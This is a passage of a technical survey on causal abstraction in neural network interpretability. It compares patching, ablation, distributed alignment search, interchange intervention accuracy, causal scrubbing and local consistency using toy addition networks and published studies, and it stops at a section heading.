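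Patching and causal abstraction also rest on different assumptions. *Position* (2026), a paper on causal claims in interpretability, lists three for patching: the patched components cover all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate dormant parallel circuits, and the output metric reflects the property of interest. For causal abstraction, it lists the assumption that the network still corresponds to the algorithm under intervention. Using one name for both operations does not test any of these assumptions.

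Causal mediation analysis measures how much of an input's effect passes through a chosen component. When the input changes from (1, 3, 5) to (4, 5, 6), the total rises by 6, from 9 to 15. To find the part that passes through $h_1$, one runs the network on (4, 5, 6) but holds $h_1$ at its value from (1, 3, 5). Network A then gives $4 + 6 = 10$ instead of 15, so the indirect effect is 5. Network B gives $1 + 11 = 12$, so the indirect effect is 3. Holding both hidden neurons gives 9 in either network, so the indirect effect is 6 and the hidden layer mediates the entire change.

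In the framework, complete mediation corresponds to a chain of three variables, input → mediator → output, with no arrow that bypasses the mediator. The chain shows the path of the effect, but its middle variable is just the raw activations, not translated into a quantity like $a + b$. The same chain is therefore a correct abstraction of both networks, although they add in different ways.

For ablation, the algorithm has an input, an output and a switch. The switch is 0 when the chosen component has its normal value for that input, and the ablation sets the switch to 1. Researchers also specify the behaviour they expect after the ablation. For example, a captioning model without the concept "dog" should get pictures of dogs wrong and describe everything else as before. The abstraction holds if the ablated network behaves this way. Circuit analysis uses the same three variables, but the switch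 cuts all connections outside the circuit, and researchers expect the model to still do the task. Causal scrubbing, which resamples activations throughout the network, also fits this template.

The switch records whether a behaviour survives when something is removed. The algorithm has no variable for the concept itself, such as "dog", and the values it might take. Geiger and colleagues point out that ablation can therefore help determine whether a model uses a concept, but not how. The switch is also 1 whether the researchers inserted zero, a mean or another input's activation, so nobody could tell from the algorithm alone which they used.

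Sparse autoencoders are small networks that learn to rewrite an activation as a much longer list of features, most of them zero, and to reconstruct the activation from that list. Researchers hope that each feature will stand for one concept. Causal abstraction treats the encoder and decoder as a lossless change of variables, so researchers can run interchange interventions on features instead of neurons. This treatment is correct only if the reconstruction is perfect, and Geiger and colleagues acknowledge that in practice it never is. It therefore leaves out the reconstruction error, which may contain information that the original network uses. It also doesn't establish what the features mean, so researchers need another method to match them with the algorithm's variables.

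Distributed alignment search starts from the algorithm instead. It rotates an activation into new coordinates, swaps some of them between source and base, and adjusts the rotation until the network's outputs match the algorithm's predictions as closely as possible. It can therefore find a variable spread over many neurons. Swapping coordinates along the directions that a linear probe finds can also test whether the network uses them.

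Whether a neuron appears to affect a network's output can depend on which interventions one counts. Suppose Network A has a third hidden neuron that also feeds into the total but is 0 on every input. Swapping its value between inputs, which is an interchange intervention, never changes anything. Steering adds a vector to an activation to change a model's behaviour, and adding 5 to this neuron changes the total on (1, 3, 5) from 9 to 14. The framework can represent steering if one defines $\omega$ on steering interventions, but Geiger and colleagues warn that an analysis without interchange interventions will fail to uncover how the network reasons, even if it shows how to control it.

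Attribution methods also fit the framework, as a two-variable chain in which the input causes the output. Integrated Gradients can compute an interchange intervention if the baseline is the source's activation. For $h_1$ in Network A, the value is 4 and the baseline is 9, so the attribution is $-5$, which equals the original total of 9 minus the total of 14 after the swap. LIME fits the two-variable chain as well, but it gives the same explanation for Network A and Network B, and Geiger and colleagues say that without further grounding such methods do not reveal "anything meaningful about the abstract causal structure" between input and output. By their account, a method can fit the framework without providing evidence about what happens inside a network.

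### The case for unification

The framework makes some vague terms precise. Researchers often speak of "features" without saying whether they mean neurons, directions in activation space or whole attention heads. Geiger and colleagues require only that interventions on different features give the same result in either order, and that a later intervention on a feature override an earlier one. Setting a neuron to a fixed value meets both conditions, but flipping it between 0 and 1 does not, because a second flip restores the original value. Under this definition, features need not be linear directions, and the usefulness of any particular set of features has to be tested by experiment.

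Causal abstraction also makes methods easier to compare. Principal component analysis, sparse autoencoders, probes and distributed alignment search all produce candidate features, and researchers can run the same interchange interventions on each set. The RAVEL benchmark does this for facts about entities such as cities. Swapping a good feature for a city's language should change the language the model gives, but not the continent or time zone. This is fairer than comparing one method's reconstruction error with another's probe accuracy.

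Some results carry over from one setting to another by proof. If an algorithm is an exact transformation of a network, and a simpler algorithm is an exact transformation of the first one, then the simpler algorithm is an exact transformation of the network. Ideas carry over too. The Stanford AI Lab post describes how researchers turned the test into a training method by swapping activations during training and rewarding the network for giving the output the algorithm predicts. In the addition example, this would push Network B to become more like Network A.

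Finally, causal abstraction makes claims falsifiable. The claim that $h_1$ is aligned with $S$ predicts an output of 14, so Network B's output of 12 refutes it for that network, whereas the claim that a neuron "represents" $a + b$ predicts little. Geiger and colleagues contrast neural networks with weather, brains and economies, where nobody can set the small-scale variables at will. Researchers can set every neuron in a network exactly, so they have little excuse for leaving claims untested.

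None of these gains requires treating evidence for one method as evidence for another. For example, the proof about chains of algorithms lets researchers transfer a result along a chain only after someone has established each link.

### Three choices behind a faithfulness score

Exact abstraction is too strict for most real networks. *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) treats causal abstraction as a necessary condition for a valid interpretation, but notes that an all-or-nothing relation makes it hard to reason about partial explanations. Geiger and colleagues therefore also define approximate abstraction, which turns the exact equation into a score:

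$$\mathrm{score} = \mathbb{S}_{i \sim P}\big[\mathrm{Sim}\big(\tau(\mathcal{L}_i),\, \mathcal{H}_{\omega(i)}\big)\big]$$

$\mathrm{Sim}$ measures the similarity or distance between the two results, $P$ is the distribution of interventions, and $\mathbb{S}$ is a statistic, such as the mean, that combines the $\mathrm{Sim}$ values into one number. IIA is the special case in which $\mathrm{Sim}$ is 1 if the outputs are equal and 0 otherwise, and $\mathbb{S}$ is the mean. The error formula in *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* has much the same form as this general formula.

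The definition leaves all three choices open, and they can decide the verdict. Here is Network B again, with the same hypothesis that $h_1$ stands for $a + b$:

| Pairs of inputs | Comparison of the totals | Statistic | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | equal or not | share equal | 0.10 |
| all | within 1 or not | share within 1 | 0.28 |
| all | absolute difference | mean | 3.3 |
| all | absolute difference | maximum | 9 |
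| only pairs with the same $b$ | equal or not | share equal | 1.00 |

After a swap, the difference between the two totals equals the difference between the base's $b$ and the source's $b$, and this determines every score. Although the hypothesis is false, it gets a perfect score on a badly chosen set of pairs.

Geiger and colleagues deliberately leave the choices open, writing that "which metric of faithfulness is correct will depend on the situation". Someone concerned with safety, for instance, may need a perfectly faithful explanation for some inputs and care much less about others. This flexibility is sensible, but it means two researchers can agree on the network, the algorithm, the alignment and the formula, and still disagree about whether the explanation is valid. They can use the framework to state the disagreement precisely, provided they report their choices.

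Some recent papers build the choices into their definitions. *Arithmetic in the Wild* (2026), a study of how Llama reasons about cyclic concepts, defines causal abstraction relative to a chosen dataset of input pairs. *PLOT* (2026), which proposes a way to locate an algorithm's variables in a network, uses a task-dependent criterion for whether two outputs match. A reader who sees only the two IIA figures would not know about these choices.

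An average also hides where an explanation fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 small to compute "($o_1$ and $o_2$) or $o_3$", where each of the three statements is true half the time. At one location in the network, the hypothesis that the activation represents the final answer had an IIA of about 0.78. They then looked for groups of inputs within which swapping activations gave the predicted result. They found two, one where "$o_1$ and $o_2$" was true and one where it was false. The location tracked only $o_3$, which equals the final answer whenever "$o_1$ and $o_2$" is false.

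The score of 0.78 is about what we would expect from such a location. If $o_3$ is true in the source, which happens half the time, the swap gives the predicted answer. If it is false, the swap works only when "$o_1$ and $o_2$" has the same truth value in both inputs, which has probability $\tfrac{9}{16} + \tfrac{1}{16} = 0.625$. The expected IIA is therefore $0.5 + 0.5 \times 0.625 \approx 0.81$. So a location that lacks part of the computation can still score high enough to make the hypothesis look mostly correct.

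Li and colleagues found a similar pattern in Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small model from Google. The model was given ten statements about who filled which container with which drink, then answered a question about one of them. The hypothesis was that it uses the statement's position in the list to find the answer. Swapping activations between two inputs gave the predicted results in both directions for only 24% of input pairs. The hypothesis worked well for statements near the start or end of the list and poorly for those in the middle, so a claim about this model should state which positions it covers. When a classifier used the model's internal features to select inputs on which the hypothesis should hold, IIA among them was 98%.

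Some false explanations pass IIA tests. In *Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) compared more than thirty metrics on systems with known explanations, including a gas, a predator–prey simulation, a 1970s processor and a small transformer compiled from a program. In six further experiments, they subtly broke a correct explanation and checked whether each metric's scores changed significantly. IIA detected two of the six failures. They note that even a perfect IIA does not prove exact abstraction, because IIA compares only outputs, and intermediate variables may still behave differently.

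Méloux and colleagues' metric, causal abstraction error, detected all six failures. It averages the mismatch over interventions on one or several variables and adds noise to the parts of the system the explanation leaves out. Without this noise, it missed two of the failures. Méloux and colleagues designed both the failures and the metric, which gives it an advantage, but their results show that metrics within causal abstraction can give different results for the same explanation. They acknowledge that their metric does not rule out alignment maps complicated enough to make a bad explanation pass.

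Whether adding noise to the leftover parts is a fair test depends on the claim being tested. In the version of Network A with a third neuron that is always 0, noise in that neuron would change the total and count against the explanation. Yet the explanation is entirely correct about what the network does on real inputs. It would mislead only someone who wanted to know what happens when steering or something else pushes the network's activations outside their normal range.

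### Several definitions of causal abstraction

The exact relation also has more than one version. An exact transformation allows any translation of states and interventions that satisfies the equation. Constructive abstraction, the version in the addition example, also requires a separate set of neurons for each variable. A test based on interchange interventions covers only values that some input produces. Distributed versions first change the coordinates.

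A network can satisfy one of these and fail another. Suppose Network A treats any $h_1$ above 18 as if it were 18. Two digits never add up to more than 18, so every interchange intervention gives the predicted total. But the network fails if the definition also covers other values, because setting $h_1$ to 25 on the input (1, 3, 5) gives 23, while the algorithm gives 30.

Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, write that "there is currently no unified formalism for causal abstraction", and that researchers do not agree on which version suits which situation. They propose unifying the versions using category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. Their framework covers exact transformations, constructive abstraction and the interchange version, and formally defines the distributed abstractions that earlier work had left implicit. This clarifies how the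 versions are related, but researchers still have to decide which one to use for a given claim.

Lorenz and Tull also add a stricter version of causal abstraction. The usual definitions require the two models to agree on the results of interventions. In the stricter version, each rule of the algorithm must also correspond to a specific part of the network. They leave for future work the question of how often ordinary examples of causal abstraction would meet this condition.

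## Three tests built on causal abstraction that accept different explanations

The tests that researchers run check only part of what causal abstraction requires. *A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) examines three of them. All three take the network as a graph of computing steps, the explanation as a smaller graph, a pairing of each node in the explanation with a node in the network, and a set of inputs. But each test accepts some explanations that another rejects.

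### How each test works

Interchange intervention accuracy, which is based on the interchange test of Geiger and colleagues, compares only the outputs of the network and the explanation after matching swaps in both.

Causal scrubbing comes from Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022). An explanation implies that many changes inside the network should make no difference to its output, and scrubbing makes as many of these changes as possible at once. Recall the two networks that add $a$, $b$ and $c$. The hidden neurons of Network A hold $a + b$ and $c$, while those of Network B hold $a$ and $b + c$. To test the explanation that $h_1$ holds $a + b$ and $h_2$ holds $c$, one proceeds as follows:

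1. Record the output on a base input. On (1, 3, 5), it is 9 for both networks.
2. Split the network's graph into a tree, so that every path from input to output has its own copy of the input. The two neurons can now receive different inputs.
3. Give $h_1$ a random input on which $a + b$ is still 4, such as (4, 0, 7), and give $h_2$ a random input on which $c$ is still 5, such as (8, 2, 5).
4. Run the network again and see whether the output has changed.

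The values in the explanation are still 4, 5 and 9, so if the explanation is right, the network's output should still be 9. Network A gives $4 + 5 = 9$, but Network B gives $4 + 7 = 11$. In a deeper network, the procedure works backwards from the output and repeats step 3 at every node. Parts that the explanation leaves out get their activations from any random input. Scrubbing never intervenes on the explanation and uses it only to determine which replacements are permitted.

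The tree matters when a node affects the output along several paths. Suppose A feeds B and C, B also feeds C, and both B and C feed the output D. Interventions on this graph can make D depend on at most two different inputs, one through B and one through C. The tree has one copy of B on the direct path to D and another on the path through C, so D can combine three inputs. This makes scrubbing stricter in some cases, but its running time can grow exponentially with the size of the explanation.

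Redwood Research measures the result as the share of the network's performance that survives:

$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{scrubbed}}}{L_{\text{random}} - L_{\text{model}}}$$

Here $L_{\text{model}}$ is the original network's average loss, $L_{\text{scrubbed}}$ is its average loss after scrubbing, and $L_{\text{random}}$ is the average loss with the correct answers shuffled among the inputs.

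The last test, locally consistent abstraction, checks each computing step separately. It grew out of Jenner's *Research agenda*, which looked for ways to simplify a computation without losing its structure. For each node $X$ of the explanation, it requires

$$f_X\big(\tau(p)\big) = \tau\big(g_X(p)\big)$$

where $p$ stands for the values that enter the matching node in the network, $g_X$ is the network's rule for that node, $f_X$ is the explanation's rule, and $\tau$ translates the network's values into the explanation's. One can translate first and then compute, or compute first and then translate, and the result must be the same. Researchers can learn the translations, and an explanation passes if any set of them works. In the agenda, Jenner pointed out two useless ways to satisfy such a condition: keep the whole computation, or keep no information at all. The later version prevents the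 second by requiring that the output stay untranslated.

### Explanations that pass one test and fail another

| Explanation | Interchange test | Causal scrubbing | Local consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| describes a mechanism that never affects the output | passes | passes | fails |
| carries the whole input along | fails | passes | fails |
| leaves out one of two identical mechanisms | fails | fails | often passes |
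| copies a chaotic simulation at lower precision | large error | large error | small error |

For the first row, suppose Network A has a third hidden neuron that holds $c$ but has no influence on the total, and that in the explanation this neuron computes $a \times b$. Swapping its value changes neither the network's total nor the explanation's, so the false claim passes both tests that compare only outputs. It fails local consistency because the neuron holds 5 on both (1, 3, 5) and (2, 3, 5), while $a \times b$ is 3 on the first and 6 on the second, so no translation can be right for both. Jenner and colleagues suggest that a preference for simple explanations might exclude such false claims, but they do not know whether it would exclude all of them.

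The explanation in the second row is almost uninformative. It has a node for every node in the network, and each only stores everything that enters it. The only input with the same stored values as (1, 3, 5) is (1, 3, 5) itself, so scrubbing makes no replacements. The explanation therefore gets a perfect score for any network, including Network B. It fails the other two tests because they compare its output with the network's, and it never computes a total.

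This is less of a problem if researchers treat such an explanation as a starting point. Redwood Research recommends beginning with broad claims and making them more specific while tracking the score. In a small transformer that checks whether parentheses are balanced, an explanation that specified which three attention heads matter and what information two of them use recovered 88% of the loss. Adding a claim about what information the third head uses lowered the figure to 72%. The second explanation is more specific and permits more replacements, so the first isn't better just because it scored higher.

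In the third row, a network computes the same number twice, in neurons $u$ and $v$, and outputs their average. The explanation mentions only $u$. If the number is 4 on the base and 10 on the source, swapping $u$ gives an output of 7, but the explanation predicts 10. Scrubbing also changes the output, because it gives $v$ a random input. But as long as $u$ and $v$ come from the same input, their average equals $u$, and the explanation is locally consistent. Another version of this last test draws the two values from separate inputs, and the explanation would fail it.

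It is not obvious which verdict is right. Jenner doubts that the second copy is "important for the output" if we care only about real inputs, where it never makes a difference. Méloux and colleagues want explanations tested for this kind of omission, and they note that the researcher's own list of relevant variables largely goes unchecked in existing tests. An explanation can leave out $v$ if it is only used to predict the output, but not if someone plans to edit $u$.

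The example in the last row is a double pendulum, where tiny differences grow rapidly. The network simulates it with 64-bit numbers, and the explanation describes the same simulation with 32-bit numbers. Suppose rounding adds an error of one in ten million at each step, and existing error doubles with each step. After 24 steps the error exceeds 1, and the explanation no longer predicts the network's output. Local consistency adds up only the new error at each step, which comes to about 0.000002, so by that measure the explanation describes the rule the network follows almost perfectly.

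An explanation that is an exact causal abstraction always passes the interchange test and local consistency. It may still fail scrubbing, because the tree can produce combinations of activations that interventions on the original graph never do. Jenner and colleagues think there are probably no other implications between the tests, although they had not written down a counterexample for every pair.

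### A false explanation that survives every single swap

The interchange test has changed over time. In early papers, Geiger and colleagues intervened on only one node of the explanation at a time. Jenner and colleagues constructed a false explanation that this version cannot detect. Their example network uses five identical nodes and a majority vote to output whether a number $b$ lies between 5 and 10.

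| Node | What the network computes | What the explanation claims |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $5 \le b \le 10$ | $b \ge 5$ |
| 3 and 4 | $5 \le b \le 10$ | $b \le 10$ |
| 5 | $5 \le b \le 10$ | $5 \le b \le 10$ |
| output | at least three nodes are true | at least four nodes are true |

The explanation gives the right output for every $b$ and makes the right prediction after any single swap. In the network, one changed node cannot override the other four, so the output stays the same. In the explanation, if $b$ is in the interval, the four unchanged nodes are true, which is enough. If $b$ is outside, only two nodes are true, and one swap can raise that to at most three, which is too few. Interchange intervention accuracy is therefore 100% for any inputs.

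Swapping two nodes at the same time reveals the error. With 7 as the base and 1 as the source, swapping nodes 1 and 2 leaves three true nodes in each graph, so the network outputs true and the explanation outputs false. If the possible inputs are 1, 7 and 18, this double swap gives matching outputs for only six of the nine pairs of base and source.

Scrubbing replaces all five nodes at once. With 7 as the base, node 1 may get its activation from 7 or 18, because both are at least 5. The network's node is really checking the whole interval, so it is true for 7 and false for 18. The same reasoning gives the rest of the table:

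| Base | Nodes 1 and 2 | Nodes 3 and 4 | Node 5 | Chance that the output is true |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | false | each true half the time | false | 0 |
| 7 | each true half the time | each true half the time | true | 11/16 |
| 18 | each true half the time | false | false | 0 |

In the middle row, the majority needs at least two true nodes among the first four. Of their 16 equally likely combinations, $6 + 4 + 1 = 11$ have at least two true nodes. If the three inputs are equally common, the average output after scrubbing is $\tfrac{1}{3} \times \tfrac{11}{16} = \tfrac{11}{48}$, or about 0.23. The original average is $\tfrac{1}{3}$, so scrubbing rejects the explanation.

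The current versions of all three tests reject explanations like this one. But a perfect score in an early paper is weaker evidence than a perfect score in a later paper that swaps several nodes together, even though both scores are called interchange intervention accuracy.

### Errors that cancel in the average

Scrubbing detected the false explanation because the average output changed. It compares the averages before and after scrubbing, so it misses errors that cancel out. For Network B, the average total over all triples of digits is 13.5 both before and after scrubbing, so the false explanation passes if researchers want to explain that average. If they measure the average absolute error instead, it rises from 0 to 3.3, and the explanation fails.

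In *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023) looked for such failures in small computations whose true explanation they knew. Scrubbing did well when the computation was accurate. One computation added four digits in a fixed order. They tested all 24 possible orders as explanations, and the loss was generally higher for explanations that got more of the computation wrong.

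It did worse on a computation that was supposed to add a list of numbers ending in +1 or −1 but always gave an answer 2 too high. According to the false explanation, the last number did not matter, so scrubbing replaced it at random. A quarter of the time, +1 became −1 and the error fell to 0. Another quarter of the time, −1 became +1 and the error rose to 4. Otherwise the error stayed at 2. The average error was still 2, so the loss recovered was 100%. Errors can cancel this way only if the model is imperfect, because an error of zero cannot fall. Real language models never predict text perfectly, so this condition is easy to meet.

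Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs. But if part of a network's behaviour is random interference, a researcher may have reason to use the average loss, in order to explain why the network does well overall without accounting for the noise. Scrubbing's inventors disagreed on this point.

Redwood Research had also warned that scrubbing can accept false or incomplete explanations. For instance, an explanation that leaves out the components counteracting a rule of thumb can make the rule appear to account for more of the performance than it does. Buck Shlegeris, one of scrubbing's inventors, replied to the study by Scheurer and colleagues that he regretted presenting scrubbing as a test of hypotheses. He preferred to say that it computes a strong prediction from a hypothesis, and that a wrong prediction counts against the hypothesis. He also suggested choosing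 the permitted replacements that make an explanation look worst. One of the study's authors thought this would avoid the failures in their main examples.

### Would the strictest standard settle it?

Jenner and colleagues judged that the tests would often give similar results in practice, but they ran no experiments to check this. Most of the other evidence compares scrubbing with ablation or with less formal arguments, and it is mixed. One researcher found that published explanations of networks that do modular arithmetic held up well under scrubbing. Previous work had given six lines of evidence for the standard account of induction heads, which continue a repeated sequence by finding what followed the current word earlier. But under scrubbing, the simple version of this account recovered only 35% of the loss in a two-layer model. Redwood Research raised this to 86% by allowing information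 to flow along more paths.

*Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports a similar gap. It validates its circuits by replacing everything outside them with mean activations, but describes them as "not fully faithful by the standards of causal scrubbing". In early experiments, meeting just one of causal scrubbing's two conditions was much harder than passing the mean-ablation test.

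Researchers also have some incentive to avoid the harder test. Shlegeris later wrote that few people had built on scrubbing, partly because it is annoying to implement and "makes your explanations look bad". He admitted he did not really know what a middling score meant. If people mostly publish results from tests their explanations pass, disagreements between tests will rarely appear in the literature, even if they are common.

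Jenner doubts that it would be better to require an explanation to pass all three tests, or to be a full causal abstraction of the network's tree. A stricter standard makes acceptable explanations harder to find, and may make them larger because they have to include more of the network. People hope that strictness helps an explanation hold up on unfamiliar inputs, but it's unclear how much it does. Strictness could even be harmful for some uses, such as mechanistic anomaly detection, where researchers learn an explanation of a model's normal behaviour and raise an alarm when it fails on a new input. A very strict standard might force the explanation to include the abnormal mechanism, and then the alarm wouldn't go off.

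These doubts seem justified. Requiring explanations to pass all three tests would rule out the 32-bit account of the pendulum and the account that leaves out a duplicate neuron, though each is a good answer to some question. Someone who intends to edit activations has a strong reason to test effects all the way to the output. Jenner sees no clear reason to favour any one of the tests for predicting behaviour on new inputs.

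### Finding the disagreements in a common language

Jenner and colleagues used causal abstraction to find these disagreements. Full causal abstraction compares all the explanation's variables after an intervention. The interchange test compares only the output, and local consistency compares only the next step. Scrubbing also compares outputs, but on a tree and with fewer kinds of swap. Describing the tests this way lets researchers trace each conflict to a particular component. Jenner regards the existing combinations of components as largely historical accidents. For example, researchers who use the tree don't have to compare averages.

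One commenter disagreed about which differences were essential, and argued that the tree makes scrubbing more expressive rather than stricter, because it allows claims such as "this head matters only to that later head". The commenter also thought that scrubbing could be extended to swaps that change the explanation's values, but that nobody had written this up. Jenner mostly agreed, but worried about how freely scrubbing lets researchers rewrite a network's graph before testing it. After enough rewriting, an explanation may no longer make a precise claim about the original computation.

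A more formal unification can make the differences harder to see. Because scrubbing never intervenes on the explanation, Geiger and colleagues represent scrubbing with the same model they use for circuits, which consists of an input, an output and a switch. The explanation being tested is not part of this model and affects only which inputs the algorithm samples. They also define the score by whether the outputs are equal, whereas Redwood Research compares average losses. In the example where the sums are always 2 too high, suppose the behaviour to preserve is the network's own answer. The scrubbed answer equals the original answer only when the replacement has the same last number, which happens half the time. The false explanation therefore scores 50% in the framework's version of scrubbing and 100% in Redwood Research's version.

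## Untrained networks and spurious features that pass causal abstraction tests

In the addition examples, the researcher says in advance which neuron stands for which variable. Nobody can do this by hand for a language model whose activations contain thousands of numbers, so researchers usually let a program search for the alignment. The program keeps the alignment that scores best, and that score can be excellent even when the network does not implement the algorithm.

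### How distributed alignment search works

Networks can spread a variable over several neurons. Suppose Network C also adds $a$, $b$ and $c$, but its two hidden neurons hold $S + c$ and $S - c$, where $S = a + b$, and it outputs the first neuron's value. On the base (1, 3, 5) the neurons are 9 and −1, and on the source (4, 5, 6) they are 15 and 3. An algorithm that computes $S$ and then adds $c$ would output 9 + 5 = 14 on the base if its $S$ were replaced with the source's. In Network C, swapping in the source value of the first neuron gives 15, and swapping in that of the second leaves the output at 9.

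Network C does contain $S$, because the two neurons add up to $2S$ and differ by $2c$. Swapping the sum while keeping the difference gives neurons of 14 and 4, and a total of 14. Apart from scale, the sum and difference are the coordinates after rotating the axes by 45 degrees.

Distributed alignment search finds such coordinates automatically. It was a group around Atticus Geiger that developed it, and it works as follows:

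1. Choose how many of the new coordinates will stand for each variable.
2. Draw a base and a source, and compute the algorithm's output after the swap.
3. Convert both activations with an alignment map $\phi$, copy the chosen coordinates from the source to the base, convert the result back with $\phi^{-1}$, and run the rest of the network.
4. Adjust $\phi$ by gradient descent to make the algorithm's output more probable. The network's own weights stay fixed.
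5. After many rounds, measure interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on new pairs.

The map must be invertible, so that converting an activation and then converting it back recovers the original. The definition of causal abstraction sets no other limit on the map, so researchers must choose which class of maps to allow. The narrowest class leaves the neurons as they are. Researchers usually choose rotations, which let them find a variable that lies along some direction in activation space. With a non-linear map, such as a reversible neural network, they can also find variables that lie along curves.

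Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) point out in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that early work on causal abstraction used the first class and later work used rotations. Two papers can therefore report the same IIA under different assumptions about how networks store information.

### A map that matches any network to any algorithm

Sutter and colleagues proved that without a limit on the alignment map, any algorithm for a task is a causal abstraction of any network that solves the task. This covers all interventions that take their values from real inputs. The theorem has five assumptions:

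- The possible inputs are countable. All finite texts are, for example.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activation at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activation that leads to it.
- The network has enough neurons, in the right order, to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron and leave one spare in every layer.
- The network solves the task.

Sutter and colleagues also proved that a transformer with random weights meets the second assumption with probability 1, if one ignores rounding. Network B, with its hidden neurons $a$ and $b + c$, does not meet it, because the inputs (1, 3, 5) and (1, 7, 1) both produce the activation (1, 8). It would meet the assumption if it had a third hidden neuron that held $b$ and had no effect on the total.

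An absurd algorithm illustrates how the proof works. It first computes $a - c$ and then adds $b + 2c$, which always gives the right total, but nothing in Network B resembles it. When the value of $a - c$ from (4, 5, 6) replaces the value from (1, 3, 5), the algorithm predicts $-2 + 3 + 10 = 11$.

The alignment map can give every input its own code number and write it into all three coordinates. The base becomes (135, 135, 135) and the source (456, 456, 456). Swapping the first coordinate gives (456, 135, 135). No real input has these coordinates, so we can choose which activation the inverse map assigns to them. The coordinates also identify both the base and the source, so we can work out that the algorithm predicts 11. We then choose an unused activation that gives a total of 11, such as (5.5, 5.5, 0), and do the same for every other mixture of codes, matching the algorithm's prediction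 each time.

The map always has enough activations, because there are only countably many mixtures, while each output has a small region of uncountably many activations that all lead to it. In a deeper network, one repeats the construction layer by layer, and the spare neuron keeps the base's code for later use.

The finished map is a lookup table that contains the algorithm's answers. It works for any network that keeps different inputs distinguishable and can reach every output. The theorem proves only that such a map exists, so training could still have failed to find anything like it.

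### Near-perfect scores on untrained models

Sutter and colleagues first tried this on hierarchical equality, the shape-matching task from *Causal Abstraction* with two pairs of short vectors instead of shapes. They trained a network with three hidden layers of 16 neurons to more than 99% accuracy and tested three algorithms against it. One first checks both pairs for equality, one first checks only the left pair, and one just copies the first vector.

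When the alignment map was a rotation, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) for the two equality algorithms fell substantially in the third layer. From this drop, a researcher might have concluded that the network stores the equalities early and then combines them. But when the map was a reversible network, IIA was close to its maximum in every layer. The most complex maps still achieved an IIA above 80% on networks with random weights.

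IIA for the copying algorithm stayed at about 50% with every kind of map. The theorem implies that a perfect map exists, so Sutter and colleagues investigated why they had not found one. They saw no two identical activations among 1.28 million inputs, which suggests that the activations retained the necessary information. A map trained on only 1,000 examples reached an IIA of over 99% on those examples, but one trained on 1.28 million did not exceed 55% even on its training data. The map was probably too small for such a large lookup table. Limited capacity therefore offers some protection against spurious matches in practice, but how well this works depends on the algorithm.

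They then tested indirect object identification in Pythia, a family of language models with saved copies from throughout training. The algorithm has one variable, which records whether the names come in the order ABAB ("A and B … A gave it to B") or ABBA. The models had from 31 million to 410 million parameters, and only those with at least 160 million learned the task. But with a non-linear map, IIA was 100% for untrained models of every size. For the two smallest models, IIA was somewhat lower after training than before.

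The theorem does not cover models that fail the task. These models can still get a perfect IIA, because IIA compares outputs only after a swap, and the inverse map can turn the swapped coordinates into an activation that leads to the right name. Using the same sentence as base and source would expose the problem, because the map and its inverse would cancel out and the model would give its own, often wrong, answer.

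Training did change how complex the map had to be. The largest model began to learn the task at around step 3,000:

| Alignment map | IIA during training |
|---|---|
| reversible network, 8 layers | near-perfect from the start |
| reversible network, 4 layers | mostly near-perfect, with a dip at step 1,000 |
| reversible network, 1 or 2 layers | perfect only later in training |
| linear | close to perfect only at the end, and roughly follows the model's own accuracy |

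Sutter and colleagues say they cannot formally justify their intuition that the linear map shows what the model has learned, while the other maps supply the answer themselves. The linear map's IIA was sometimes higher than the model's accuracy, so even a linear map may learn part of the task.

They call the resulting problem the non-linear representation dilemma. A researcher who allows only linear maps will miss any variable that a network stores non-linearly, and there is good evidence that such variables exist. For example, some language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. But a researcher who allows every map learns nothing from a perfect score, and there is no principled way to choose a limit between these extremes. Probing had the same problem several years earlier, because a powerful probe can learn to compute a property instead of finding it in the activations. Researchers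 proposed several remedies but never agreed on one.

### Thousands of explanations for one small network

False explanations can pass even without powerful alignment maps. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) studied networks small enough to enumerate possible explanations and count how many met the usual criteria. Each explanation consisted only of a choice of neurons and a rule for which of their activations count as 0 and which as 1, with no rotations or learned maps.

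Their first network had two hidden layers of three neurons and computed exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of its two inputs is 1. There are several ways to build XOR from simpler operations. One is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check separately for "only the first" and "only the second" and accept either. Méloux and colleagues looked for explanations in two ways:

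- **Circuit first.** They listed the possible circuits, ran each one with the rest of the network removed, and kept those that always gave the right answer. For each of these circuits, they listed every consistent way to interpret its neurons as logic gates.
- **Algorithm first.** They took the two ways of computing XOR described above and looked for sets of neurons that matched their intermediate steps with an IIA of 1.

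The first search found 85 perfect circuits with an average of 535.8 interpretations each, for a total of 45,543 explanations. The second found 159 perfect alignments, including some for each algorithm. So by the field's own criteria, the network computes XOR in both ways and in many different places.

They then trained many more networks on various logic gates. As the hidden layers widened from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 with the first method and from 8 to 3,700 with the second. The medians exclude networks for which a method found no explanation. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one perfect alignment, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but the effect levelled off after four gates.

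The totals overstate the disagreement somewhat, because two explanations count as incompatible even if they only place the same algorithm in different neurons, and many of the circuits probably differ only in connections that hardly matter. But the network also aligned perfectly with two different algorithms, which is a conflict for anyone who wants to know which one it uses. Preferring the simplest explanation did not narrow the options to one either.

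It is uncertain how far this extends to large models, where nobody can list all the circuits. Méloux and colleagues trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 valid circuits in its last few layers alone. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at scale should show why.

They also discuss whether explanations need to be unique. In physics, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian formulations of mechanics describe the same motion in different terms, and physicists use whichever is convenient. Several explanations of a network may be equally acceptable for predicting or controlling its behaviour, but not for saying which steps the network carries out.

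### The dispute over subspace illusions

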